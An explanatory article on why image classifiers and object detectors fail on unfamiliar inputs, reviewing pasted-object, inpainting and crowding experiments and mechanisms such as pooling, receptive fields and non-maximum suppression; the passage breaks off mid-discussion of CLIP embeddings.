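# Why image classifiers fail on unfamiliar inputs, and what added objects reveal about their decision rules

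## How an image classifier decides, and what out-of-distribution means

Image recognition is the branch of computer vision in which a program names what a picture shows. Such programs label everyday photographs accurately but can fail badly when a scene contains something unusual. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) ran one on a photograph of a living room, and it marked and named objects including a chair, a cup and a book. When they pasted in an elephant from another photograph, the program missed the elephant at many positions, labeled it a chair at one, and stopped detecting the cup or the book at several. Explaining these errors requires some background on how the program computes a label from a picture, and on how its training pictures relate to the pictures it is given later.

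### From pixels to a label

The simplest image-recognition model is a classifier, which gives a whole image one label from a fixed list. Its input is a grid of numbers. A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a photograph 384 pixels on each side has 442,368. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are stacks of layers. Each layer uses adjustable weights to compute new numbers from the previous layer's output.

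In a convolutional network, the standard design of the 2010s, the first layer slides small filters across the image's pixels. Each filter gives a large number wherever its pattern occurs, such as an edge at some angle. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, so their features cover larger patches of the image and can respond to an ear, a wheel or a stretch of grass. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet, a convolutional design with as many as 152 layers.

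The last of these layers produces a stack of maps, one per feature, each recording how strongly that feature occurs at each position. A single label needs a single summary, and pooling supplies it by combining the features from many positions. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed global average pooling, which replaces each map with its average and so "sums out the spatial information". The network then has a figure for how much of each feature the image contains, and no record of where. A weighted sum of these figures gives each class its logit, the raw score before any conversion to probabilities. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed that the same sum can be rearranged by position:

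$$z_c=\sum_k w_{ck}\Big(\sum_u a_{ku}\Big)=\sum_u\Big(\sum_k w_{ck}\,a_{ku}\Big)$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$, $a_{ku}$ is the strength of feature $k$ at position $u$, and $w_{ck}$ is the weight of that feature for the class. A true average would also divide by the number of positions, which only changes the scale. Every position contributes to the score, and contributions from the carpet and the window are added in the same way as those from the object.

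The main alternative to averaging, max pooling, keeps only the strongest response on each map. Zhou and colleagues trained one network both ways and got almost the same error on a standard test, 35.0% with averaging and 35.6% with max pooling.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. In an example from *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), a 16-by-16 grid gives 256 patches. Self-attention layers then update each patch's vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the patches, where the weights depend on how well the vectors match. Distant patches can therefore influence each other from the first layer, whereas an early convolutional layer combines only neighbouring parts of the image. One extra vector, the class token, gathers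 information from the patches, and the network computes the logits from it. Averaging the patch vectors instead works about as well.

Whatever the design, the softmax function then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier has three classes, and a photograph of a cow produces logits of 4 for cow, 2 for horse and 1 for sheep. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The label is "cow", and the confidence (the probability of the top class) is 84%. If a change elsewhere in the picture raises the horse logit from 2 to 5 without affecting the other two, cow drops to 27%, and horse rises to 72% and becomes the label, although the cow logit is still 4. Because the probabilities of the three classes must sum to one, this classifier would label even a photograph of an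 elephant as a cow, a horse or a sheep.

### Detectors, CLIP and vision-language models

The living-room experiment used a detector, which draws boxes around objects and gives each box a label and a score. To do this, it repeats something like the classifier's computation for many regions of the same image. It can return any number of boxes, and users normally ignore those with low scores. A detector can therefore miss an object altogether, whereas a classifier with a fixed list of labels always returns one of them.

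CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has no fixed list of classes. It consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that does the same for text. Training on image-caption pairs moves the vectors of matching pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify a picture, the user writes a short caption for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a cow", and CLIP returns the caption whose vector is closest to the image's vector. The classes still compete with one another, but the user can change them without retraining the model.

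A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Usually, an image network converts the image into vectors, which a language model processes alongside the words of the question. The language model then generates the answer one token at a time, using a softmax over its whole vocabulary at each step. The answer depends on the wording of the question as well as the image, which complicates any comparison with a classifier.

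### What training rewards and what a test can measure

A network's weights start out random. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. In the cow example it is 0.17 with the original logits and 1.33 once the horse logit has risen. Training minimises the average loss over $n$ labelled images:

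$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's output for image $x_i$, and $y_i$ is the correct label. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) presents this as a practical substitute for what we would like to minimise, the average loss over the entire population of images and labels from which the examples came. That population is the training distribution. The formula doesn't take into account why an answer is right, so if stronger weights on grass lower the average loss on cow pictures, training will strengthen them.

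ImageNet is one of two datasets that recur throughout the research. It holds about 14 million images, but the name usually refers to the subset that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Its builders searched for the class names on image search engines, in several languages, and paid online workers to confirm that each result showed the class. Each image has one label, even if it shows several things. About 120 of the classes are dog breeds. In 2011 the challenge's organisers added a task that also required programs to locate the object, to test whether they had learned its appearance "rather than its image context".

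COCO, short for Common Objects in Context, is the usual dataset for detectors. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, wanted cluttered everyday scenes, so they searched the photo site Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car" instead of single objects. They collected 328,000 images covering 91 categories, with an average of 7.7 labelled objects per image. Only 10% of the images show a single category, compared with more than 60% of the ImageNet images they examined. Workers also traced the outlines of individual objects, for 80 of the categories in the first release. Rosenfeld and colleagues used these outlines to cut an elephant out of one photograph and paste it into another, which they call transplanting.

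Researchers test a trained model on images that they kept out of training. ImageNet's validation and test images came through the same kind of search and checking as its training images, so the test gives a fair estimate of the error rate on pictures gathered this way. But a regularity introduced by the search engines or by photographers' habits will appear in both the training and test images, so a rule that relies on it scores as well as one that relies on the object.

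*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy example in which the training images showed stars only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules can sort these images: one based on shape, one on the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and one on location. A small network easily sorted new images with the same layout, but it did no better than random guessing when location no longer indicated the answer. Testing it on more images with the original layout would not have exposed the problem. The researchers designed the example to produce this failure, and they note that a convolutional network could not have used location in this way. They use the term "shortcut" for a rule that passes the usual test but fails under changed conditions.

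*Dive into Deep Learning* has a less artificial story, though it is an anecdote about an unnamed company. The company trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine and was a disaster in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with one simple texture. (The book also recounts, as fact, how the US Army trained a tank classifier that had only learned to recognise shadows. Geirhos and colleagues list that one as a legend.)

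### Two kinds of shift

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is an image that the training distribution would rarely or never produce. Researchers usually classify such inputs as cases of covariate shift or semantic shift.

*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images, $P(x)$, between training and test, while the distribution of labels for a given image, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. A standard example is a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested on cartoons of them, since a cartoon cat is still a cat. Under semantic shift, new classes appear. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system that encounters a bicycle when bicycles were not among its categories. It contrasts this with a system that has to work at night among familiar kinds of object,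 which is covariate shift.

The elephant in the living room is an example of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct labelling rule stays the same. The detector had trained on elephants and had the right label available, and only the setting was unfamiliar. Cases like this reveal more about a model than new classes do. Some rule would give the right answer both before and after the change, so a failure shows that the model uses a different one. If the labelling rule could change arbitrarily, so that the correct label for every cat became "dog", no training method could prepare a model for the change.

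The line between a new class and an unusual example of a known class is not always sharp. Yang and colleagues imagine a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles that is then given a cat. The cat is a new class if the model has learned "dog", but only an unusual example if it has learned "animal". They also describe a newer usage in which an image counts as OOD whenever the model misclassifies it. This definition suits engineers who want an alarm for errors, but it can't help explain why unfamiliar images cause errors, because it defines unfamiliar images as the ones the model gets wrong.

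### When the training data are secret

Showing that an image lies outside the training distribution takes work even when the training set is public. One earlier collection of supposedly new classes for ImageNet models contained "pastry dough", although "dough" is an ImageNet class. To avoid such mistakes, Yang and colleagues spent 20 hours choosing 637 classes by hand and another 6 hours removing images that might be mislabeled.

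For most VLMs, outsiders cannot run this kind of check. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, point out that developers keep most mainstream VLMs closed or release only the weights, and that training on open-ended web data leaves no fixed list of classes for deciding what is new. They therefore define OOD by how weakly training is likely to have covered an object. OpenAI has also not published CLIP's training pairs.

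The web is full of collages, film stills and joke photographs, and some of them probably show an elephant indoors. If a vision-language model names the elephant correctly, it may have learned a rule that holds in any room, or it may have trained on similar pictures. If it fails, the picture was not necessarily out-of-distribution. For these models, it is safest to describe a strange test image as unusual among the photographs people take.

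### What the experimenter changes

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) counts both changes of style and adversarial examples (images with small alterations computed to cause an error) as covariate shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that even within one type of shift, different families carry different risks and need different remedies. To find out which evidence a model uses, it is more practical to sort experiments by what the experimenter changes than by type of shift.

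Pasting, image generation or physical placement can add an object without changing the rest of the picture. If the model's answer about another, uncovered object then changes, the addition caused it. Changing the surroundings keeps the object but alters its context, which is everything else in the image, including any companion objects. When a cow is moved from a pasture to a beach, for example, the drop in accuracy measures how much the answer depended on the pasture. Altering the pixels keeps both object and scene but changes how they look, through blur, noise, a different surface texture or redrawing as a sketch.

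Some experiments fall into more than one of these groups. Pasting an elephant into a picture of a living room creates abrupt edges around its outline, and Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that these edges may themselves be out-of-distribution. Some of the apparent effect of the unexpected object could therefore come from unusual pixels.

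## Pasting an unexpected object into a scene

The result from one elephant in one living room could be a fluke, so Rosenfeld and colleagues also generated test images automatically. They drew random pairs of photographs from COCO's 2017 validation set, picked a random object in one photograph, and pasted it into the other. Then they moved the object across the scene in steps of 10 pixels, keeping it entirely inside the frame, and ran detectors at each position. A typical pair gave about a thousand test images. They skipped objects too big to move much and objects so small that they were recognisable only in their original surroundings.

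They used five detectors, all trained on COCO, so each one already had a label for whatever they pasted in. The strongest was a version of Faster R-CNN, a design that first proposes regions likely to contain an object and then classifies each region. Its mean average precision on COCO was 43, against 21 for the weakest. (Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a detector for finding the objects of a class without adding false boxes. The mean is taken over all classes.)

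### What happened as the object moved

As the elephant moved through the living room, the detector's score for it jumped up and down, and at many positions its box disappeared. Its label also changed, and besides the chair, Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* mentions a sheep among the wrong answers. The detector also changed its labels for objects that the elephant did not touch. With the elephant at one position, it labeled a real chair as a couch.

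The researchers added a computer keyboard to a picture of a table with hot dogs. The strongest detector found the keyboard with high confidence, but it now labeled a partly covered hot dog as a sandwich and a doughnut. With the keyboard in other positions, it labeled the area under the table as a couch and one hot dog as a teddy bear. The researchers also uploaded a couple of these images to Google's public image-recognition site, which can read text. It read the same sign as "dog bi" with the keyboard in one place and "La Cop" with it in another, although the keyboard was far from the sign both times.

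We need Rosenfeld and colleagues' statistics, rather than these examples, to know how common the errors are. The researchers chose the examples by ranking the test images according to how many new object classes the detector reported after the pasting, which puts the most dramatic failures first.

### How often a placement changed the detections

For the statistics they took 29 images and moved the pasted object in steps of 5 pixels. At each position they compared the detector's boxes with those it had drawn on the original photograph. They paired up boxes of the same class so as to make the total overlap as large as possible, and then computed a matching score:

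$$S=\frac{\sum_m w_m}{\max\big(|D'|-1,\ |D|\big)}$$

Here $w_m$ is the overlap of matched pair $m$ (1 for identical boxes), $|D|$ is the number of boxes on the original photograph, and $|D'|$ is the number after pasting. Subtracting one accounts for the pasted object's own box.

Suppose the detector originally finds four objects. If it finds the same four in exactly the same places, plus the elephant, the score is 4/4, or 1. If the cup disappears and nothing else changes, the score is 3/4. Because of the subtraction, a detector that finds the original four still scores 1 if it misses the elephant but reports one other object that isn't there.

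The researchers then counted the share of positions at which the pasted object had "affected" the detections, for several thresholds:

| Positions included | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 10.3% | 20.6% | 31.3% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| All positions, ignoring class labels | 6.6% | 15.9% | 25.7% | 52.6% | 75.5% |
| No original object more than 20% covered | 3.1% | 6.7% | 8.2% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
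| No original object covered at all | 2.4% | 4.5% | 4.95% | 9% | 22.4% |

The most striking number here, 75.6%, is also the least informative because it uses an overlap threshold of 0.99. If a box 100 pixels wide moves sideways by one pixel, its overlap with the old box falls to 0.98, which fails that threshold. Ignoring the class labels makes almost no difference in that column, so nearly all of these "affected" positions involve boxes that shifted, appeared or vanished, and many of the shifts may be too small to notice.

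At a more sensible threshold of 0.5, the object affected 20.6% of positions, but only 4.5% of those where it covered none of the original objects. Most of the changes therefore happened where the pasted object hid part of another, which naturally makes that object harder to recognise. But if a detector judged each object only on its own pixels, the 4.5% figure would be zero.

The exact value is uncertain for several reasons. The thousands of positions come from only 29 images, so they amount to far fewer independent tests, and a few sensitive scenes could produce the whole effect. Rosenfeld and colleagues don't name the detector behind the figures. They also define "affected" in two ways. In their text, the matching score has to fall below the threshold, but in the note beneath their results, the threshold is the minimum overlap for any one box to count as matched. Losing the cup in the example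 above would count only under the second definition, since 0.75 is above 0.5. Finally, they compare new detections with old ones, not with the correct labels, so a position also counts as affected when the detector corrects an earlier mistake there.

### Objects that never appear together

Some combinations of objects, probably including an elephant beside a bookshelf, may never occur in the training images. Rosenfeld and colleagues concede that expecting a network to handle such pairs is arguably too much, but they don't think it's reasonable to require every pair in the training set either. COCO's 80 categories form 3,160 pairs, not counting the different ways to arrange the objects. People can recognise objects out of context, although more slowly.

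To avoid unfamiliar pairs of objects, the researchers copied an object to another place within its own photograph. They tried this on four randomly picked images with the strongest detector, which still made errors. It labeled a cow's foot near a television as a remote control, and the bottom of a partly hidden plant near a person's hand as a handbag or a cup. The researchers give no error rate for this variant, and some copies covered other objects.

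A much larger experiment supports this. In *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, Wang and Su (2019) tested eight detectors, including commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They added to each scene an object of a category it already contained, such as a bird among other birds. The added object was chosen to look similar, resized to match, and placed so that it didn't overlap any existing object. They then checked whether the detections from the original image stayed the same, ignoring any detection of the added object. Of 292,206 images, 38,345 (13.1%) failed this check. In the failures that Wang and Su inspected by hand, the detectors had missed objects or reported ones that were not there, but had not changed any labels.

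Wang and Su were searching for errors, so the 13.1% is not a base rate. Their program placed objects close to existing ones. Whenever a placement caused an error, the program moved the object towards the middle of the group and kept the new image if the error persisted. All 9,386 relocated images are therefore failures. Without them, 28,959 of 282,820 images failed, or 10.2%.

A smaller trial by Wang and Su comes closer to a base rate. They added a bird to 50 COCO photographs, either at random positions or near an existing object, again without overlap. Random placement changed other detections in 9.8% of 14,850 images, and nearby placement in 17.0%. The random figure is about twice the 4.5% from 2018, but the detectors, images and scoring rules differ, so the gap means little. The comparison between random and nearby placement is more informative because both used the same photographs and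 detectors.

Detectors can also do well with objects in the wrong place. Borji (2020), in *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors*, pasted nine objects, among them a bear, a train and an oven, into 100 fashion photographs and ran four detectors on the 900 resulting images. Average precision for the pasted objects was 56.2, close to the same detectors' average of about 58 on ordinary COCO images at the same overlap threshold. The comparison is rough, because COCO contains many small objects that are hard to find anywhere. Results ranged from 87.0 for the bear to 6.3 for the surfboard, which Borji thought was somewhat hard for people too. Borji saw no dramatic failure overall, but the experiment measured only whether detectors found the pasted object, not how they handled the rest of the picture.

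### Pasted edges and generated objects

All of these experiments used cut-outs, which have abrupt outlines, lighting from another photograph and sometimes a different sharpness. Any of these could disturb a detector. To show that the images looked natural, Wang and Su compared the distribution of edge directions before and after pasting and found about 99% agreement. This is weak evidence, since most of the pixels in each picture had not changed. A better control would paste in a patch with the same kind of outline but no recognisable object, but the 2018 statistics include no such comparison.

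Researchers can also insert objects with a generative inpainting model, which fills a masked region with content that follows a text prompt and blends into the surrounding pixels. In *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) used one to build COinCO, a set of 97,722 altered COCO images. In each image, they replaced one random object with an object from a randomly chosen COCO category. They then used three large vision-language models to assess whether the new object's location, size and co-occurrence with other objects were plausible. All three models gave the same verdict on 73,929 images, classifying 64,879 of those as out of context. On a sample of 1,000, their verdicts matched human judgments 95.1% of the time.

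One of COinCO's preliminary checks comes close to measuring detection failures, though COinCO was not designed to do so. People marked whether the requested object had appeared in each of 1,000 generated images, and four detectors then searched for it. The best, YOLOv8x, found 68% of the objects that people had marked as present. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, found only 39%. These miss rates are high for objects without pasted outlines. However, there is no matching figure for the same objects in suitable scenes, and some of the generated objects may be badly drawn.

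The question can't be answered from the finished dataset, because the researchers kept an image only if YOLOv8x found the new object within three attempts. This rule excludes the cases in which an unexpected object goes undetected. The edits also replace an object instead of adding one, so each image loses a familiar object as well as gaining an unexpected one.

Inpainting also leaves editing traces. When Yang and colleagues ran forgery-detection programs on COinCO, the best one rated an altered pixel as more likely to be altered than an untouched pixel about 97% of the time. An object detector may ignore these traces, but the fact that an image looks smooth to people doesn't guarantee that it will. Yang and colleagues also found that newer image generators made more realistic pictures but were worse at drawing objects out of context, which makes it harder to test detectors on realistic images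 of out-of-place objects.

### The boats that became seals

Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran into the same difficulty in a small study of wildlife monitoring, *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*. They tested a detector that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. On unaltered test images, its precision was 94% and its recall was 97%. They took 44 images in which it had found seals and used an inpainting model to try to replace the seals with boats. Only 20 of the edits produced a plausible boat, and the detector still reported a seal in 10 of those.

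The detector reported a seal in 10 of the 20 edits that drew a boat, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 27% to 73%. The other 24 edits removed the seal without drawing a boat, and the study's totals imply that the detector still reported a seal in 8 of them. The difference between 10 in 20 and 8 in 24 could easily be due to chance.

The experiment's design may also have made the mistake more likely. The inpainting model painted each boat into a region with the outline of a seal, so the boat probably had some of the seal's size and shape. The researchers suspect that the detector confuses certain textures and contours of boats with those of seals. This confusion could come from the seal-shaped regions or from a general weakness with boats. The researchers had also removed photographs without a seal on floating ice from the training set, to avoid having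 too many empty examples. This may have left the detector with few chances to learn what is not a seal.

Simply removing the seals gave cleaner results. When the inpainting model filled their outlines with ice or water, the detector detected nothing in 36 of the 44 images. In some pictures, however, removing one seal raised the detector's confidence in another. Because no foreign object was added, this is evidence that changing one part of an image can affect detection elsewhere even without a strange combination of objects, although the filled region could still contain unusual pixels.

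### When a second label is also correct

The experiments so far used detectors, and repeating them with a single-label classifier would create a new problem. If someone pastes an elephant into an ImageNet photograph labeled "guitar" and the classifier predicts "elephant", the usual scoring counts this as an error, even though the picture contains an elephant. The softmax adds to the problem, since a higher elephant logit lowers the probability of "guitar" even if the guitar logit has not changed.

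A drop in accuracy after pasting therefore includes both real mistakes and answers that correctly name the pasted object. A fairer test would count as errors only answers that fit neither object, such as "accordion". It could also track whether adding the elephant lowered the guitar's logit or only produced a higher logit for the elephant. Detectors mostly avoid the problem because they give each object its own box.

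Another solution is a classifier that gives each class an independent score, so that "keyboard" and "monitor" can both be right. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, trained one on COCO's 80 categories and tested it by removing objects. For a photograph with a keyboard, they made one version without the keyboard and several others that kept the keyboard but each removed one other object. The version without the keyboard should have the lowest keyboard score, but in 34% of cases at least one version that still contained the object scored lower. In 24% of cases, the average score of the versions that kept the object was lower than the score of the version without it.

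The second-label problem doesn't affect these numbers, and no unfamiliar object was added. Imperfect removal could inflate them, since a leftover trace of the keyboard would raise the keyboard score in the image that should score lowest. Even so, the classifier often gives "keyboard" a higher score for a desk with a monitor and no keyboard than for a keyboard without a monitor, so it is using more than the keyboard's appearance.

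### Newer detectors

A brief search found no published full repeat of the transplant test on detectors from 2024 to 2026, though one may exist. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment found, which covers only part of the test. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, they tested detectors that take a text prompt instead of a fixed list of classes. They used prompts of up to four random nouns to inpaint strange objects onto roads, then checked whether the detectors found them.

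Grounding DINO's miss rate depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt "object", it missed 16% of the generated objects and 14% of the real objects in the original photographs. With "something on the street", it missed 54% of the generated objects and 44% of the real ones. The generated objects were therefore harder to find, but only slightly so with the better prompt.

The researchers then took selected street scenes and made 2,000 versions of each, with a random object at a random position on the road. Grounding DINO repeatedly missed objects in some areas and found every one in others. These clusters of misses remained when the object was always a robot, which suggests that position mattered more than the kind of object. Their locations changed with the scene, the prompt and the detector, so they are not fixed blind spots in the camera's view. However, every inpainted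 region was the same size, whether the road there was near or far, so the object's scale may have looked wrong at some positions.

This is good evidence that the first effect from 2018, an object going undetected at some positions, also occurs in more recent detectors and without pasted outlines. It doesn't test the other two effects, because a prompt as general as "object" leaves no specific label to get wrong, and Mütze and colleagues did not measure whether the new object changed the detection of others.

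*MultiTest* (2024) describes a tool that tests for that kind of interference automatically. The tool inserts objects into camera images and matching laser scans, and flags a possible defect if detections that were correct before the insertion change. *MObI* (2025) used a generative model to reinsert 372 objects into driving scenes, and in one example shown in the paper, the boxes around the untouched objects stayed almost identical. That case was much easier than an elephant in a living room, because the inserted object was an ordinary road object and the detector used laser measurements as well as a camera.

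## How an object in one place changes the answer about another

In the 2018 experiment, pasting an object into a picture sometimes changed a detector's answers about objects that the pasted one did not touch, so those answers must have depended on pixels elsewhere in the picture. This can happen in several ways, the simplest of which requires only the averaging step at the end of a classifier.

### Averaging the evidence

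With average pooling, the logit of class $c$ is a mean over the $N$ positions in the image:

$$z_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u} M_c(u)$$

$M_c(u)$ is the local evidence for class $c$, the weighted sum of the features at position $u$. Zhou and colleagues call the full grid of these values a class activation map. In a photograph of a domed building, their map for "dome" was strong on the round upper part and their map for "palace" on the flat lower part, so different parts of one photograph can support different classes. For the activity "brushing teeth", the map highlighted the toothbrush. Local evidence can also be negative, because training can give a feature a negative weight for a class.

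Suppose a classifier divides a photograph into 100 patches and has only two classes, "cup" and "chair". The evidence for "cup" adds up to 400 and the evidence for "chair" to 200. Averaged over the patches, this gives logits of 4 and 2, and the softmax gives "cup" 88%. Someone then pastes an elephant over 20 patches of bare wall that had contributed nothing to either class. Photographs labeled "cup" rarely contain elephants, so training may have given elephant-like features negative weights for that class. If each of the 20 patches contributes −10 to "cup" and nothing to "chair", the total for "cup" falls to 200 and its logit to 2. Each class then gets 50%, even though the cup's own patches contribute the same evidence as before.

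If "elephant" is a third class with a logit of 5, and "cup" and "chair" both have logits of 2, "elephant" gets 91% of the probability and the other two get less than 5% each. But "elephant" would win even if the cup's logit stayed at 4. It would then get 71%, and "cup" would get 26%. That part of the change is only the second-label problem described earlier. The interference is the fall in the cup's logit from 4 to 2.

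According to the formula, a smaller elephant should lower the cup's logit less. An elephant on 5 patches instead of 20 would lower it only to 3.5, which leaves "cup" at 82%. The elephant's distance from the cup should make no difference, because the mean doesn't depend on position.

With max pooling, the elephant can still interfere with recognition of the cup. It can no longer dilute the cup's strongest features by covering bare wall, but it can raise the maximum of a feature with a negative weight for "cup", and one patch may be enough.

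The numbers in this example are invented, and a real elephant might have almost no effect on the cup's logit. The example also assumes that the features at the cup's patches stay fixed when something else in the picture changes, but in a deep network they often don't.

### Receptive fields and crowding

The receptive field of a feature is the area of the image whose pixels can affect it. A filter in the first layer that covers 3 by 3 pixels has a receptive field 3 pixels wide. A second such layer widens it to 5 and a third to 7. Networks also reduce the resolution of their feature maps, which makes the field grow much faster. After five halvings, neighbouring positions on a map are 32 pixels apart in the image, and each further 3-by-3 layer adds 64 pixels to the width. A feature centred on the cup can respond to an elephant on the other side of the picture, though pixels near the middle of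 the field usually have the most influence.

Experiments on crowding give some evidence that neighbouring objects interfere with each other. In human vision, crowding occurs when people can recognise an object at the edge of their view on its own, but not when other objects, called flankers, are close to it. Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, trained small convolutional networks to recognise even handwritten digits, then placed other characters beside the digits. The networks had not learned the flankers' classes, so none of their errors could come from correctly naming a flanker.

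Accuracy fell as the researchers added flankers or moved them closer. Odd digits did slightly more harm than characters from a collection of handwritten alphabets, probably because the digits activated more of the filters that the networks had learned for digits. Printed letters did the most harm, even though they looked less like the handwritten digits. Volokitin and colleagues attribute this to the letters' many edges and white pixels. About 40% of the pixels in the letter images were white, compared with 20% for the digits. This fits the averaging example, where an object that fills more patches has a larger effect.

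Averaging over the whole image does not explain the effect of distance, because it would treat near and far flankers alike. The researchers attribute the effect to pooling in earlier layers, which merges neighbouring responses before the network has recognised anything. Their comparison of designs only partly supports this. Networks with more pooling across positions were better at recognising digits shown alone. The harm from early pooling appeared in a different design, one that processes the image at 11 scales, when it merged the scales after the first layer.

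These networks were also very different from modern classifiers. The original images were 1,920 pixels wide, with digits 120 pixels wide, and the researchers shrank the images to 60 pixels wide for the standard networks. Each digit would then have been less than 4 pixels wide, so a single 5-by-5 filter could cover parts of a digit and its neighbour. The results may have little bearing on crowding in large photographs.

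*Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks* (2019) also reports crowding in every network it covers, and likewise suggests that local pooling may be the cause. When the networks could not recognise the flankers, their effect on any one network's answer was unpredictable. Flankers nearer the centre of the image impaired recognition more than outer ones, the opposite of what happens in people. A more sophisticated architecture reduced the problem.

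Including flankers in the training images can teach a network to cope with one arrangement of clutter without preparing it for others. Volokitin and colleagues trained networks on digits with a flanker 120 pixels away on each side, and the networks became better at recognising digits with these flankers than without them. When the researchers doubled the distance, accuracy fell below the level for digits on their own. They concluded that training on every possible arrangement is infeasible.

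### The cat that became a zebra

Detectors classify each region separately, so averaging over the whole picture can't explain their errors. The Faster R-CNN family pools features only from within a proposed region. But the region is a rectangle, so a box around a cat also contains carpet, wall and anything in front of the cat, and the detector pools their features together with the cat's. Those features also depend on pixels outside the box, because their receptive fields extend past its edges.

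Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the influence of these other pixels on a photograph of a partly hidden cat, which the detector YOLOv3 labeled a zebra. They left the visible part of the cat alone and changed everything else in stages:

| Other pixels inside the cat's box | Pixels outside the box | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Zebra |
| Unchanged | Black | Zebra |
| Black | Black | Cat |
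| Black | Random noise | Dog |

Blacking out everything outside the cat's bounding box did not correct the label. Blacking out the non-cat pixels inside the box as well did correct it, so those pixels had contributed to the mistake. Adding noise outside the box then caused a new mistake, which shows that distant pixels could also change the label. YOLOv3 classifies an object from a single cell of a feature map, so both changes must have reached that cell through its receptive field.

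This is clear evidence about one photograph and one detector, but it doesn't establish how often pixels outside an object determine its label. Black areas and random noise are also very unusual inputs. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that such interference may be the root cause of most of their results, including errors that seem to come from partial covering or a strange combination of objects. The cat is their only direct test of this hypothesis. Surrounding pixels can also help, especially when an object is too small or too well hidden to recognise from its own pixels.

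The researchers also suggest that pooling layers made the labels flicker as the elephant moved. These layers usually keep only some positions on a map, so a small shift in the picture can change which responses they keep. Earlier work had found that small shifts can greatly change a network's output.

### How one lost box releases another

A detector's last step can spread an error from one object to the next. Before this step, the detector usually has several overlapping boxes for each object. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates as follows:

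1. Keep the box with the highest score.
2. Delete every other box that overlaps it by more than a threshold, often 0.5. (Overlap here is the area that two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover.)
3. Repeat with the boxes that remain.

In a hypothetical image, two chairs stand side by side, one partly behind the other. The detector has three boxes of equal height, each 100 pixels wide. The left box fits the left chair, the right box starts 50 pixels farther right and fits the right chair, and a poor middle box straddles both. The left box scores 0.9, the middle 0.8 and the right 0.7. The middle box overlaps each of its neighbours by 0.6, while the outer boxes overlap each other by only 0.33. The procedure keeps the left box, deletes the middle one and keeps the right one, giving the correct answer of two chairs.

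Now an elephant covers the outer 20 pixels of the left chair, and the left box's score drops to 0.6. The elephant doesn't touch the other two boxes, but the middle box now has the highest score, so the procedure keeps it and deletes both its neighbours. The output is one chair in the wrong place. The right chair loses its box even though that box still scores 0.7.

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that such chain reactions could let a pasted object affect distant parts of a picture. They could have measured how often this happened by comparing the boxes before and after suppression, but they did not. A chain can pass only through overlapping boxes, and many detectors run the final suppression separately for each class, so at that stage a weakened chair box can't bring back a couch. Suppression can't start a chain by itself. Where the elephant covers none of the original objects, something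 else has to change a score or add a box first, and a wide receptive field could do that.

### One vector for several objects

CLIP has no boxes or suppression, but it has to represent everything in the photograph, such as both a pot and a chair, in a single image vector.

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, worked out where that vector should lie in an idealised version of CLIP. All vectors have length 1, and the similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. The researchers looked for the vector that is most similar to those of the two objects present and least similar to those of all other objects. If the vectors of all the objects roughly cancel out when added together, the answer is the sum of the two single-object vectors, rescaled to length 1:

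$$\mathbf{i}(x,y)=\frac{\mathbf{i}(x)+\mathbf{i}(y)}{\lVert \mathbf{i}(x)+\mathbf{i}(y)\rVert}$$

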